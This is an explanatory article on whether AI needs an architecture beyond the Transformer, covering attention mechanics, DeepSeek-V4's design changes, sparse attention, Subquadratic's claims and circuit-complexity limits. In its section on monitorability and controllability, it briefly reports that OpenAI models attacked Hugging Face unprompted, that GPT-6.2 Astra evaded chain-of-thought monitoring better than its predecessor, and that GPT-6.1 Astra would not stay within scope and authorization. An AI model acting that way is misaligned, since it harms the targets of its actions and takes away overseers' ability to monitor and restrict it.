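# Whether AI needs an architecture beyond the Transformer, for capability and for safety

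## What a Transformer is and what would count as going beyond it

The Transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017 as a way to translate between languages. Almost every leading AI model is now based on it, including the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Whether AI needs a different design is a question about both capability and safety. Some tasks may stay out of reach, or cost too much, as long as developers keep to the Transformer. A new design could also make models easier or harder for people to understand, monitor and restrict.

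The Transformer's inventors no longer agree about its future. Llion Jones, one of the eight, told a conference in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of Transformers, VentureBeat reported. Seven months later, the programme for a public debate, Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), set him against his co-author Lukasz Kaiser. Pathway sells a rival design. In September 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reported that part of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, departed from the standard Transformer design.

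### One token's way through the network

An architecture is the fixed plan of a network's computations. Training sets the weights, the numbers used in those computations, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The English-German translation model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. It had two stacks of layers, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation. Most of today's language models keep only the writing stack, and this section describes that simpler form.

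To process the third token in the text "Mary dropped her", the network first looks up the embedding for "her", a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. In the basic 2017 model, the list had 512 entries. The network then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order.

The vector then enters the first layer, which begins with attention, the operation by which each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it and from itself. Three learned multiplications turn every token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With all queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

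Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of the products of their matching entries), and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose keys have four entries, so √dₖ is 2, and the query of "her" gives dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with the three keys.

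| Token | Dot product | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| dropped | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| her | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the values are (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "dropped" and (1, 1) for "her", the weighted average for "her" is about (0.76, 0.33), with two thirds of the weight on "Mary". Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division by √dₖ, the dot products of long vectors grow so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, which leaves training with almost no signal to learn from.

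Attention also uses a mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. Softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no token receives information from the tokens after it. The network runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned multiplications. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads because a single weighted average blurs together information that several can keep separate.

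After attention comes the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In words, the network multiplies the vector x by one table of weights to widen it (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the 2017 model), sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second table to return it to its original width. The W and b terms are learned numbers shared by every position. No information passes between tokens in this step.

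Both steps add their outputs to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. If the vector for "her" is (0.5, −0.2) and attention adds (0.76, 0.33), it becomes (1.26, 0.13), leaving aside a rescaling that keeps the numbers in range. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The Bau Lab, a university group, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every layer takes its input from the same stream and adds its result back to it, so researchers trying to understand a model can study what a given layer contributed.

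The 2017 model had six such layers in each stack. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.2 for "keys" and 0.1 for "phone". The software around the network then picks a token and appends it to the text. If it picks "keys", the process repeats on "Mary dropped her keys".

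### Why training is parallel and writing is not

During training the full text already exists, so the network can predict "dropped" from "Mary" and "her" from "Mary dropped" in a single pass. The mask keeps each position from using the token it has to predict. Recurrent neural networks, the standard before 2017, carried a summary forward from token to token, so a text of n tokens took n sequential steps, however many processors were available. An attention layer takes the same number of sequential steps for a text of any length, and it passes information from any token to any later one in one step.

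The drawback is that attention must compare every token with every other. The work in an attention layer grows with n² · d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of the vectors, against n · d² for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore needs less work when n is smaller than d, which was usually true of single sentences in 2017 but is certainly not true of a model that reads whole books. At the time, the tradeoff was well worth making. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it beat the best earlier English-German systems by more than two points of BLEU, a standard score for translation.

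A Transformer can process existing text in parallel, but it must generate new text one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, developers store them in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text.

The second restriction is that the layers form a fixed sequence, and the standard design has no way to repeat them when a problem is hard. The model uses the same number of layers to produce the token that completes "two plus two is" as the token that completes a difficult proof. A longer text gives each layer more to compute with, but it does not add layers. To take more steps in sequence, the model has to generate tokens and then process them as input.

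A model can build on intermediate results by writing a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each intermediate result goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again. People can also read this text, and much of the safety debate depends on this side effect of the design.

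### Understanding, monitoring and controlling a model

*Interpretability* is how far people can work out what a network's internal parts compute. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might help with this, since researchers can inspect its weights, and they found heads in their model whose behaviour appeared to follow the grammar of the sentence. The weights show where information came from, but it is harder to work out what the feed-forward layers then do with it.

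*Monitorability* is how well an overseer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the models' chains of thought gave investigators one of their only ways to piece together what had happened. Monitorability can decline from one model to the next. In some tests, the November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading such monitoring, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

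*Controllability* is how reliably people can restrict, change or remove what a model knows or does. Between those two releases, OpenAI held back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". The company could see this behaviour but had difficulty getting rid of it.

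### Faults that are not the architecture's

Many complaints about Transformers concern something other than the architecture. An article in the newsletter *Transformer*, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, surveys researchers who doubt that larger models will be enough but disagree about why. Some blame the structure of the models, others the way developers train them. One frequent complaint is that a language model stops learning once training ends. This happens because developers freeze the weights, which the attention formula does not require, and a network of another design would also stop learning if its developers froze all its weights. Another complaint is that models need far more experience than people do. It is harder to tell whether the architecture is responsible for this. The article's example is Waymo's driving system, which is not a language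 model and has covered more than 200 million miles, while a teenager in Florida qualifies for a licence after 50 supervised hours.

Text diffusion models show how much training can change a system. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time. A diffusion model starts from a text full of blanks and fills in many of them each round, so 64 rounds might produce an answer that would otherwise take 2,000 steps. Still, one well-known diffusion model, LLaDA, uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3, as Raschka points out in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. Its developers removed the mask that hides later tokens and trained the network on a different objective.

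A model's performance also depends on the software around it, called the harness, which passes it instructions, carries out the commands it writes, and returns the results. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes having Astra use the mouse to redraw a photograph of him in a browser version of Microsoft Paint, and he attributes this sort of computer use partly to the harness. He adds that developers usually train a model with one harness in mind, so a test that uses another may understate what the model can do. Because the harness affects the score, a low or high score on such a test is only weak evidence about the architecture.

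### Three degrees of change

Architecture here means the structure of the network, apart from its training and software. Attention is the only operation in a Transformer that moves information between tokens, so it is a natural place to measure how far a new design departs from the Transformer.

A *revised Transformer* still relies on attention throughout. It may use a more efficient form of attention, or split the feed-forward layer into many sub-networks and use only a few for each token (a mixture of experts). It may also pass data through the same layers several times, which makes it a looped Transformer, the technique in the reports about Astra. Raschka argues that reusing layers merely adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. On that view, a looped model is still a Transformer.

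A *hybrid model* uses attention in some layers and a running memory in others. The running memory is a fixed-size store that the network updates at every token, and it replaces the growing key-value cache in those layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 48 layers, of which 36 use a running memory and 12 use full attention.

A *replacement* has no attention at all. The best-known example in language is pure Mamba, which relies only on a running memory. Some proposals that sound more radical are hard to place on this scale. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants networks that predict an abstract summary of a situation rather than individual words or pixels. This mainly changes what the network learns to predict, and the network could still use attention.

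The borders between these classes are loose, so bets on whether the Transformer will be replaced can be ambiguous. Two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a wager on whether a "Transformer-like model" will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. A participant in *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's prediction market on the wager, asked whether hybrids such as Jamba would count, which the proposition's wording does not settle.

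Even a more careful definition leaves some models hard to classify. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a Transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing between tokens, and it includes "linear attention", a family of cheaper variants. The running-memory layers of Qwen3-Next belong to that family, so all 48 of its layers count and the model qualifies. But Raschka also notes that these layers update their memory much as a recurrent network does. If they are classed as recurrent, only a quarter of the layers use attention and the model no longer qualifies. Raschka's own classification is also debatable. He treats Qwen3-Next as a Transformer with foreign components and IBM's Granite 4.0 as the reverse, but concedes that one could argue for putting them in a single category. Under Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture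 by 2027?*, a diffusion language model could qualify as a new architecture and a mixture of experts could not, although the network in LLaDA, a diffusion model, is closer to Llama 3 than many mixtures of experts are to the original 2017 Transformer.

Whether AI needs to go beyond the Transformer depends on what "Transformer" means. If it means the exact network of 2017, the field moved beyond it some time ago. If it means any model that uses attention, then hybrids are Transformers too, and only a design without attention, such as pure Mamba, would go beyond it. The interesting disagreements are about how much attention a capable model can do without.

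The scale can be a poor guide to safety. A hybrid changes how most layers move information between tokens, but it still has a fixed number of layers and has to write out its longer reasoning as text. A looped Transformer counts as the milder change because it keeps attention in every layer, but it can take more steps in sequence before it writes anything a person could read.

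## How scale has already changed the standard design

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers, compared with six in each stack of the base Transformer of 2017. It uses vectors of 7,168 numbers instead of 512 and accepts a million tokens. DeepSeek (2026) still calls the architecture a Transformer, but engineers have altered nearly every part inside the layers since 2017, mostly because the original parts would make a network this large unstable to train or too expensive to run.

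| Part | Transformer of 2017 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Problem behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | After each step, subtracting the mean | Before each step, without subtracting the mean | Deep stacks were hard to train |
| Position | A vector added to the embedding | A rotation of queries and keys | Texts became much longer |
| Feed-forward layer | One network for all tokens | 385 gated networks, 7 used per token | Every added weight cost computing time |
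| Keys and values | A separate set for each of 8 heads | One shared entry for 128 heads | The cache outgrew the hardware |
| Reach of attention | Every earlier token | In about half the layers, the 1,024 best-scoring entries | Work grew with the square of the length |
| Residual stream | One vector per token | Four vectors per token | One vector limited what layers could pass on |

### Normalisation, position and gates

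Normalisation rescales the numbers in a token's vector to keep them within range. The 2017 network added each step's output to the residual stream and then normalised the sum by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Every layer therefore rescaled everything that earlier layers had contributed, and developers found deep stacks of this kind hard to train. Most developers now normalise only the copy of the vector that enters attention or the feed-forward layer, without rescaling the stream itself.

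They have also simplified the calculation. RMSNorm, the usual version today, skips the subtraction and divides each entry by the root of the mean square. For the vector (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5 and its root is 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). The network then multiplies these entries by learned scaling factors. V4 applies RMSNorm a second time, to the queries and the cached entries just before attention compares them, because the resulting scores can otherwise explode during training.

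Models needed a new way to encode position once texts grew from sentences to books. Rotary position encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. It adds nothing to the embedding. If a pair turns by 10 degrees per position, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40 degrees. For a given query and key, the dot product then depends only on the 30-degree difference, so it would be the same at positions 1,007 and 1,004. The network can therefore apply what it learns about nearby words anywhere in a long text. V4 rotates only the last 64 of the 512 entries in each query and key. Its training texts started at about 4,000 tokens and grew in stages to a million.

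The feed-forward layer gained a gate. Where the 2017 version widened the vector and set negative results to zero, the modern version computes two wide vectors and multiplies them entry by entry:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂)W₃

Swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth variant of the function that sets negative numbers to zero, and ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. The first vector controls how much of the second passes through, so an entry of 3 with a gate of 0.1 becomes 0.3. Developers adopted gates because they gave better predictions for the same number of weights. Computing the gating function holds up the matrix multiplications around it, so DeepSeek proposes replacing it with one that needs no exponentials or divisions.

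### The size of the cache

The key-value cache was a minor expense when the input was a sentence. Raschka gives the formula for one layer: multiply the number of tokens by the number of heads, the size of each head, two (for a key and a value) and the bytes per number. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, needs this much for every token:

80 × 64 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB

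For a single conversation of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 300-page book, the cache takes 336 GB. That is more than four 80 GB graphics processors can hold, even without the model's weights. The hardware also has to read the cache again for every new token, so a large cache slows down text generation.

*Grouped-query attention* makes several query heads share one set of keys and values. If the 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads, with 8 query heads to each, the cache shrinks eightfold to 42 GB. Each query head still computes its own attention weights because it has a separate query.

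*Multi-head latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier model, caches a short vector for each token instead of its keys and values. It produces the short vector by multiplying the token's vector by a learned table, then uses further learned tables to turn it back into keys and values for every head. If the short vector had 512 entries, the 80-layer model would need about 10.5 GB for the cache at 128,000 tokens. Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's own experiments, the method matched ordinary attention when the developers chose the settings carefully. It saves memory, but it still compares every token with every other.

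V4 also shortens the cache by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries. About half of its layers use what DeepSeek calls Compressed Sparse Attention, which creates one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is an average with learned weights that also includes the preceding four tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. The other layers use Heavily Compressed Attention, which merges every 128 tokens into one entry. Each entry serves as both key and value for all the query heads. Because merging loses detail in recent text, every layer also keeps separate entries for the last 128 tokens.

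DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, the resulting cache takes about 2% of the memory that grouped-query attention with 8 key-value heads of size 128 would need. That baseline comes to 250 GB for 61 layers, so V4-Pro should need about 5 GB. This is plausible because about 30 layers hold 250,000 entries each, and each entry takes 576 bytes (64 numbers at two bytes and 448 at one), which makes 4.3 GB before the smaller items.

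The compression makes attention weights less informative to a person inspecting them. Each weight in the 2017 network applied to one token, but a weight in V4 can apply to a block of 128 tokens, and the weight alone does not show which token in the block mattered.

### Many experts, few of them active

Feed-forward layers hold most of a large model's weights. In the original design every one of those weights takes part in processing every token, so a model with twice the weights costs about twice as much to run. A mixture of experts loosens this link by splitting the layer into many smaller networks and using a few at a time. The network routes each token as follows:

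1. A small learned table, the router, turns the token's vector into a score for every expert.
2. The network keeps the experts with the highest scores, which in V4-Pro means 6 out of 384.
3. The chosen experts process the vector, and so does one shared expert that every token uses.
4. The network averages the chosen experts' outputs in proportion to their scores, adds the shared expert's output, and adds the total to the residual stream.

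If four experts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the network uses two, it selects the first and second and gives them weights of 0.9/1.7 and 0.8/1.7, or 0.53 and 0.47. The network makes a new selection for every token in every layer.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1,000 | about 52 | 5.2% |
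| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |

V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters (weights) as V3 but uses only 1.3 times as many per token. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, uses 4 of its 128 experts plus a shared one for each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Using only a few experts at a time saves computing time but not memory, because the next token may need any of them. Every example in Mistral's documentation runs the model on eight graphics processors.

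Without correction, a router tends to send more tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and become more useful, so the router sends them still more tokens. Because developers spread the experts over many processors, the processors holding the popular experts also become bottlenecks while others sit idle. An older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but the penalty can move the weights away from the values that predict text best.

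DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, a number that the network adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. Suppose the biases in the example have reached −0.3, 0, +0.2 and 0. The adjusted scores are 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, so the network now chooses the second and third experts. Their weights still come from the original scores of 0.8 and 0.5, so the bias affects which experts are used but not how much each one's output counts. V4 changes the biases by 0.001 per step and keeps a very small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text. Its first three layers assign experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity instead of using a learned router.

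Routing makes training more fragile. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training error to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Restarting training from an earlier point helped only temporarily. Its engineers worked around the problem by capping values inside the experts and, after each jump, temporarily using a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts. They say they do not fully understand why this works.

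In an earlier report on V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) also found that the software for running a model and the software for training it could send the same input to different experts. This destabilised reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so the developers recorded which experts each attempt used and made training use the same ones.

This training procedure does not require each sub-network to specialize in a subject, although the word "expert" suggests it. The balancing rule pushes towards an even workload, whatever the experts compute. Specialization by subject would make it easier to understand or remove part of a model, but making the experts' roles readable takes a different design.

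### How sparse attention picks its tokens

Sharing and compressing keys leaves the number of comparisons to deal with. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company introduced in V3.2, reduces it by running a cheap search first and full attention only on the results. The search component, the lightning indexer, has its own small queries and keys. It scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

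I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's heads j, w is a weight computed from the current token, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If two heads have dot products of 4 and −3 and weights of 0.5 and 2, the score is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 2. The network then runs ordinary attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, until its scores matched the distribution of the main attention weights, summed over all heads. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on 944 billion tokens, so that the model could adapt to attending only to the selected tokens.

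The loss in quality appears small. Sparse attention was the only architectural difference between the experimental version of V3.2 and its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and DeepSeek found that the two performed similarly on standard benchmarks and in blind votes by users. The sparse model scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents, though its additional 944 billion tokens of training may explain the gain. The result still makes it unlikely that sparse attention seriously harms quality. Verdict reports that the saving was large enough for DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices.

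For a text of L tokens, the main attention now needs at most L × 2,048 comparisons, down from about L²/2. However, the indexer still has to score every earlier token to find the relevant ones, which takes 999 scores for the thousandth token and 999,999 for the millionth. The total number of scores therefore still grows with the square of the length.

| Length of text | Scores by the indexer, per layer | Comparisons left for attention, per layer |
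|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 8.2 billion | 0.26 billion |
| 256,000 tokens | 33 billion | 0.52 billion |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 500 billion | 2.0 billion |

Each score takes much less computation than a full comparison, because the indexer has few heads and uses low-precision numbers. But as the text gets longer, the indexer eventually needs more computation than the attention it serves. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, estimate that this happens at about 52,000 tokens. They work for a competitor, Subquadratic, but researchers without that interest describe the same growth. *IndexCache* (2026) describes the indexer's share of attention computation as significant at long lengths, and examines whether every layer needs its own search or could reuse another's. *AttentionIndex* (2026) treats the full scan as the standard that faster methods approximate,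 and measures them by the fraction of its choices they recover. A faster search can therefore miss a token that the full scan would have found.

V4 postpones the problem by searching compressed entries. With four tokens to an entry, a million tokens need about 125 billion scores per layer instead of 500 billion, and V4-Pro then keeps the best 1,024 entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller V4-Flash keeps 512, and that it has 21 layers that search this way and 20 that attend to everything at 128-to-1 compression. The work in both kinds of layer still grows with the square of the length, but compression makes it far smaller. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache.

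If the indexer leaves out a passage, investigators can be certain that attention in that layer did not use the passage's compressed entry. But the passage may still have influenced the answer through other tokens that took in information from it earlier, so the selected entries are only a partial record of what the answer depended on.

### Subquadratic's claim to have removed the square

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, says it has made the selection step linear too, so that doubling the text only doubles the work. It launched publicly in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quotes an engineer who called the company's model either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer or "AI Theranos".

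Ramirez and colleagues report that, at a million tokens, their method needs 64.5 times less computation for attention than ordinary dense attention, which compares every token with every other. They built the model from an existing open-weight model by replacing its attention and training it further on texts of up to two million tokens. In a test that hides one statement in a mass of unrelated text, the model found the statement every time at one and two million tokens, and 98% of the time at 12 million. But they place the mechanism outside the scope of their report. Other researchers can examine DeepSeek's indexer line by line and see why it is quadratic, but they have no such description from Subquadratic.

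The data company Appen, which Subquadratic hired to test its claims, confirmed some of the numbers. It measured the attention operation at 56 times the speed of FlashAttention-2, a standard implementation of dense attention, on a million tokens. Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* reports that Appen had the operation's source code for the speed test but no access to the model's weights or training data. Press accounts disagree about how far Appen's retrieval tests went. Verdict says Appen reported near-perfect retrieval at 12 million tokens, while Clubic says the tests stopped at two million.

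Even the confirmed results leave the main question open. The 56-fold speedup is relative to dense attention. DeepSeek's sparse attention is also faster than dense attention, so the speedup does not show an advantage over DeepSeek. The retrieval test at 12 million tokens used 50 samples, each with a single target to find, and provides little evidence about reasoning that combines many passages. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Next Web that Subquadratic may have built something useful, but that "the public evidence does not yet justify the stronger claim" of having solved the problem.

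Earlier attempts at subquadratic attention also have a poor track record. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the earlier methods its author knew of either remained quadratic in practice, with a better constant factor, or did worse than full attention on capability tests. DeepSeek's method is quadratic with a better constant. Subquadratic would be an exception to this pattern if its claim held up.

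In December 2026 Subquadratic released Savant, a model that accepts four million tokens. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a 575-fold reduction in attention computation at that length and a score of 92.6% on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks. It also reports 84.5% on a test of reasoning over several documents, slightly above the 82.2% it lists for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. If outsiders reproduce these results, the objection about capability will be much weaker. Showing that the selection is linear would still require a public description of how it works.

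A model that reuses another model's weights and attends to selected tokens is closer to a revised Transformer than to a replacement. Subquadratic's chief executive, Justin Dangel, nevertheless expects that nobody will be building on Transformers in a few years.

### Wider residual streams and a lookup memory

The residual stream changed least in the years after 2017. Everything that layers pass on has to fit into one vector per token, and widening that vector would normally mean widening every layer as well, which is expensive. V4 uses a technique called hyper-connections, which gives each token four parallel vectors and keeps the layers at their old width:

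X′ = BX + C · F(AX)

X holds the four vectors. A combines them into one input for the layer F, C distributes the layer's output across the four vectors, and B mixes them with one another.

B acts at every layer, so its effects compound. If each of 61 mixing steps enlarged the signal by 10%, together they would multiply it by about 335, and if each shrank it by 10%, less than 0.2% would be left. DeepSeek found that this compounding often made training unstable when it stacked many layers with unrestricted hyper-connections.

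Its solution is to allow only mixing tables with no negative entries, in which every row and column sums to one. With two vectors, such a table might keep 70% of each and exchange 30%. The values 10 and 2 would become 7.6 and 4.4, which still total 12. This moves the signal around without amplifying it, over any number of steps. To get such a table, the network makes all the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

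Hyper-connections make each layer's contribution harder to trace, which complicates interpretability research. In the 2017 design, a layer's contribution stays where the layer put it unless a later layer cancels it. In V4, each contribution is spread over four vectors and mixed again at every later layer, in proportions that vary with the input. Researchers can still calculate where it went because the mixing is only multiplication and addition.

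Researchers at DeepSeek have also proposed a lookup memory, Engram. An ordinary Transformer has no separate place for facts about fixed phrases, so it uses some of its layers to recognize, for example, that three tokens in a row form a familiar name. Engram keeps a large table of learned vectors for short runs of tokens. A fixed formula maps the last few tokens to the entries to fetch, so a bigger table does not slow the lookup. The network then computes how much of the fetched vector to add to its stream. DeepSeek does not list Engram among its changes for V4, although V4's first three layers use a similar fixed rule to assign experts.

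### What remains of the 2017 design

DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a revised Transformer, uses 13 billion active parameters, against 37 billion for V3.2. In DeepSeek's own comparison of the two models before their final training, V4-Flash still scored higher on most benchmarks, including 68.3 against 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. DeepSeek credits better data and training as well as the architecture, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

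Outsiders can follow such changes only in open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the parameter counts or layer designs of their leading models, and OpenAI stated in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it was withholding them. Google has described Gemini models as mixtures of experts without giving their sizes. These companies may use the same techniques as DeepSeek, or better ones.

The sequence of operations from 2017 is still recognisable in V4: embeddings, alternating attention and feed-forward steps, a residual stream that collects their results, and probabilities for the next token. DeepSeek calls V4's attention "hybrid", meaning that layers alternate between two compressed forms of attention, and no layer uses a running memory.

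DeepSeek justifies these changes by their effect on compute, training stability and accuracy. It did not choose them to make the model easier to understand or restrict, so their effects on safety are by-products. The most important of these effects may come from processing long texts with less compute, which DeepSeek wanted largely so that models could reason at greater length. The number of layers is still fixed, at 61 in V4-Pro, so longer reasoning has to go through text.

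## What a network of fixed depth cannot compute

A single processor needs 999 steps to add a thousand numbers, because it adds them to a running total one at a time. Five hundred processors can add the numbers in pairs, then keep adding the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. Other tasks are harder to split up, and they are the basis of the most rigorous argument that the plain Transformer, with its fixed number of layers, is insufficient.

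### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps two of them, then another two, and so on, and the model has to say where each cup ends up.

| Positions swapped | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |

If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, cup A ends up at position 3 instead of 5. A light switch is easier to track because all that matters is whether the number of flips is odd or even, so parallel processors can count the flips in any order.

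The obvious way to follow the cups takes one step per swap, but merging consecutive swaps is faster. Swapping 1 with 3 and then 3 with 5 is the same as one rearrangement that sends the cup at 1 to 5, the cup at 5 to 3 and the cup at 3 to 1. Processors can merge all the pairs at once and then merge the results in the same way, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20. Each round depends on the one before, and doubling the number of swaps adds another round. Nobody has found a way to keep the number of rounds constant without an astronomical number of processors.

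Researchers call this kind of problem state tracking. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that it also arises when a program swaps the values of variables or when characters in a story swap objects. They prove that following a chess game can be just as hard if the record gives only the squares each piece moves from and to. Their proof uses a sequence of twelve moves that swaps two black pieces and leaves everything else in place, so a list of swaps translates directly into a list of chess moves.

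### Threshold circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The definition of TC⁰ uses circuits made of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. If four of its inputs are 1, a gate with a threshold of 3 outputs 1 and a gate with a threshold of 5 outputs 0.

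A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of such gates can solve it at every input length without getting deeper. The circuits may get larger, but the number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length. In plain words, TC⁰ contains the problems that a big enough parallel machine can solve in a fixed number of steps. Counting light-switch flips is one of them. (The theorem uses a stricter version of the class, in which one simple procedure has to generate the circuits for all lengths.)

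The proof replaces each operation in the Transformer with a small circuit. Attention averages information from many tokens, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that joining these small circuits for a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. This holds for any weights, so more training cannot take the network outside TC⁰.

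The assumption about precision is generous because it lets the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is about 20 for a million tokens. Real models use a fixed number of bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this restriction puts the theoretical model in a weaker class of circuits, which lack threshold gates and cannot even determine whether most of their inputs are ones. Raising the precision does not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to levels of precision far beyond practical use.

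### The unproven assumption

The theorem places Transformers inside TC⁰. Concluding that they cannot follow the cups also requires assuming that the cups problem lies outside TC⁰, which nobody has proved.

The evidence comes from a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five or more objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹ because, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other state-tracking task in the class can be converted into it. If circuits of fixed depth could track those objects, they could compute everything in NC¹, including the value of any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but no one has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, no one has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that computers can solve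 in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also speculate that there is a parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train Transformers at enormous scale because so much of the computation runs in parallel, but any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that these limits might even help learning by narrowing the solutions that training has to search, though they have no evidence for this.

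### What written steps add

The 2022 theorem does not cover a model that takes its own output as input. Such a model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand written steps. Each step is a small task of constant size, because it requires only the last written order and the next swap.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a model gains from different numbers of steps. The table includes a later result that tightened the paper's limit for a logarithmic number of steps.

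| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 items | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Any state tracking with a finite set of states, including the cups |
| Quadratic | about 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial | any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

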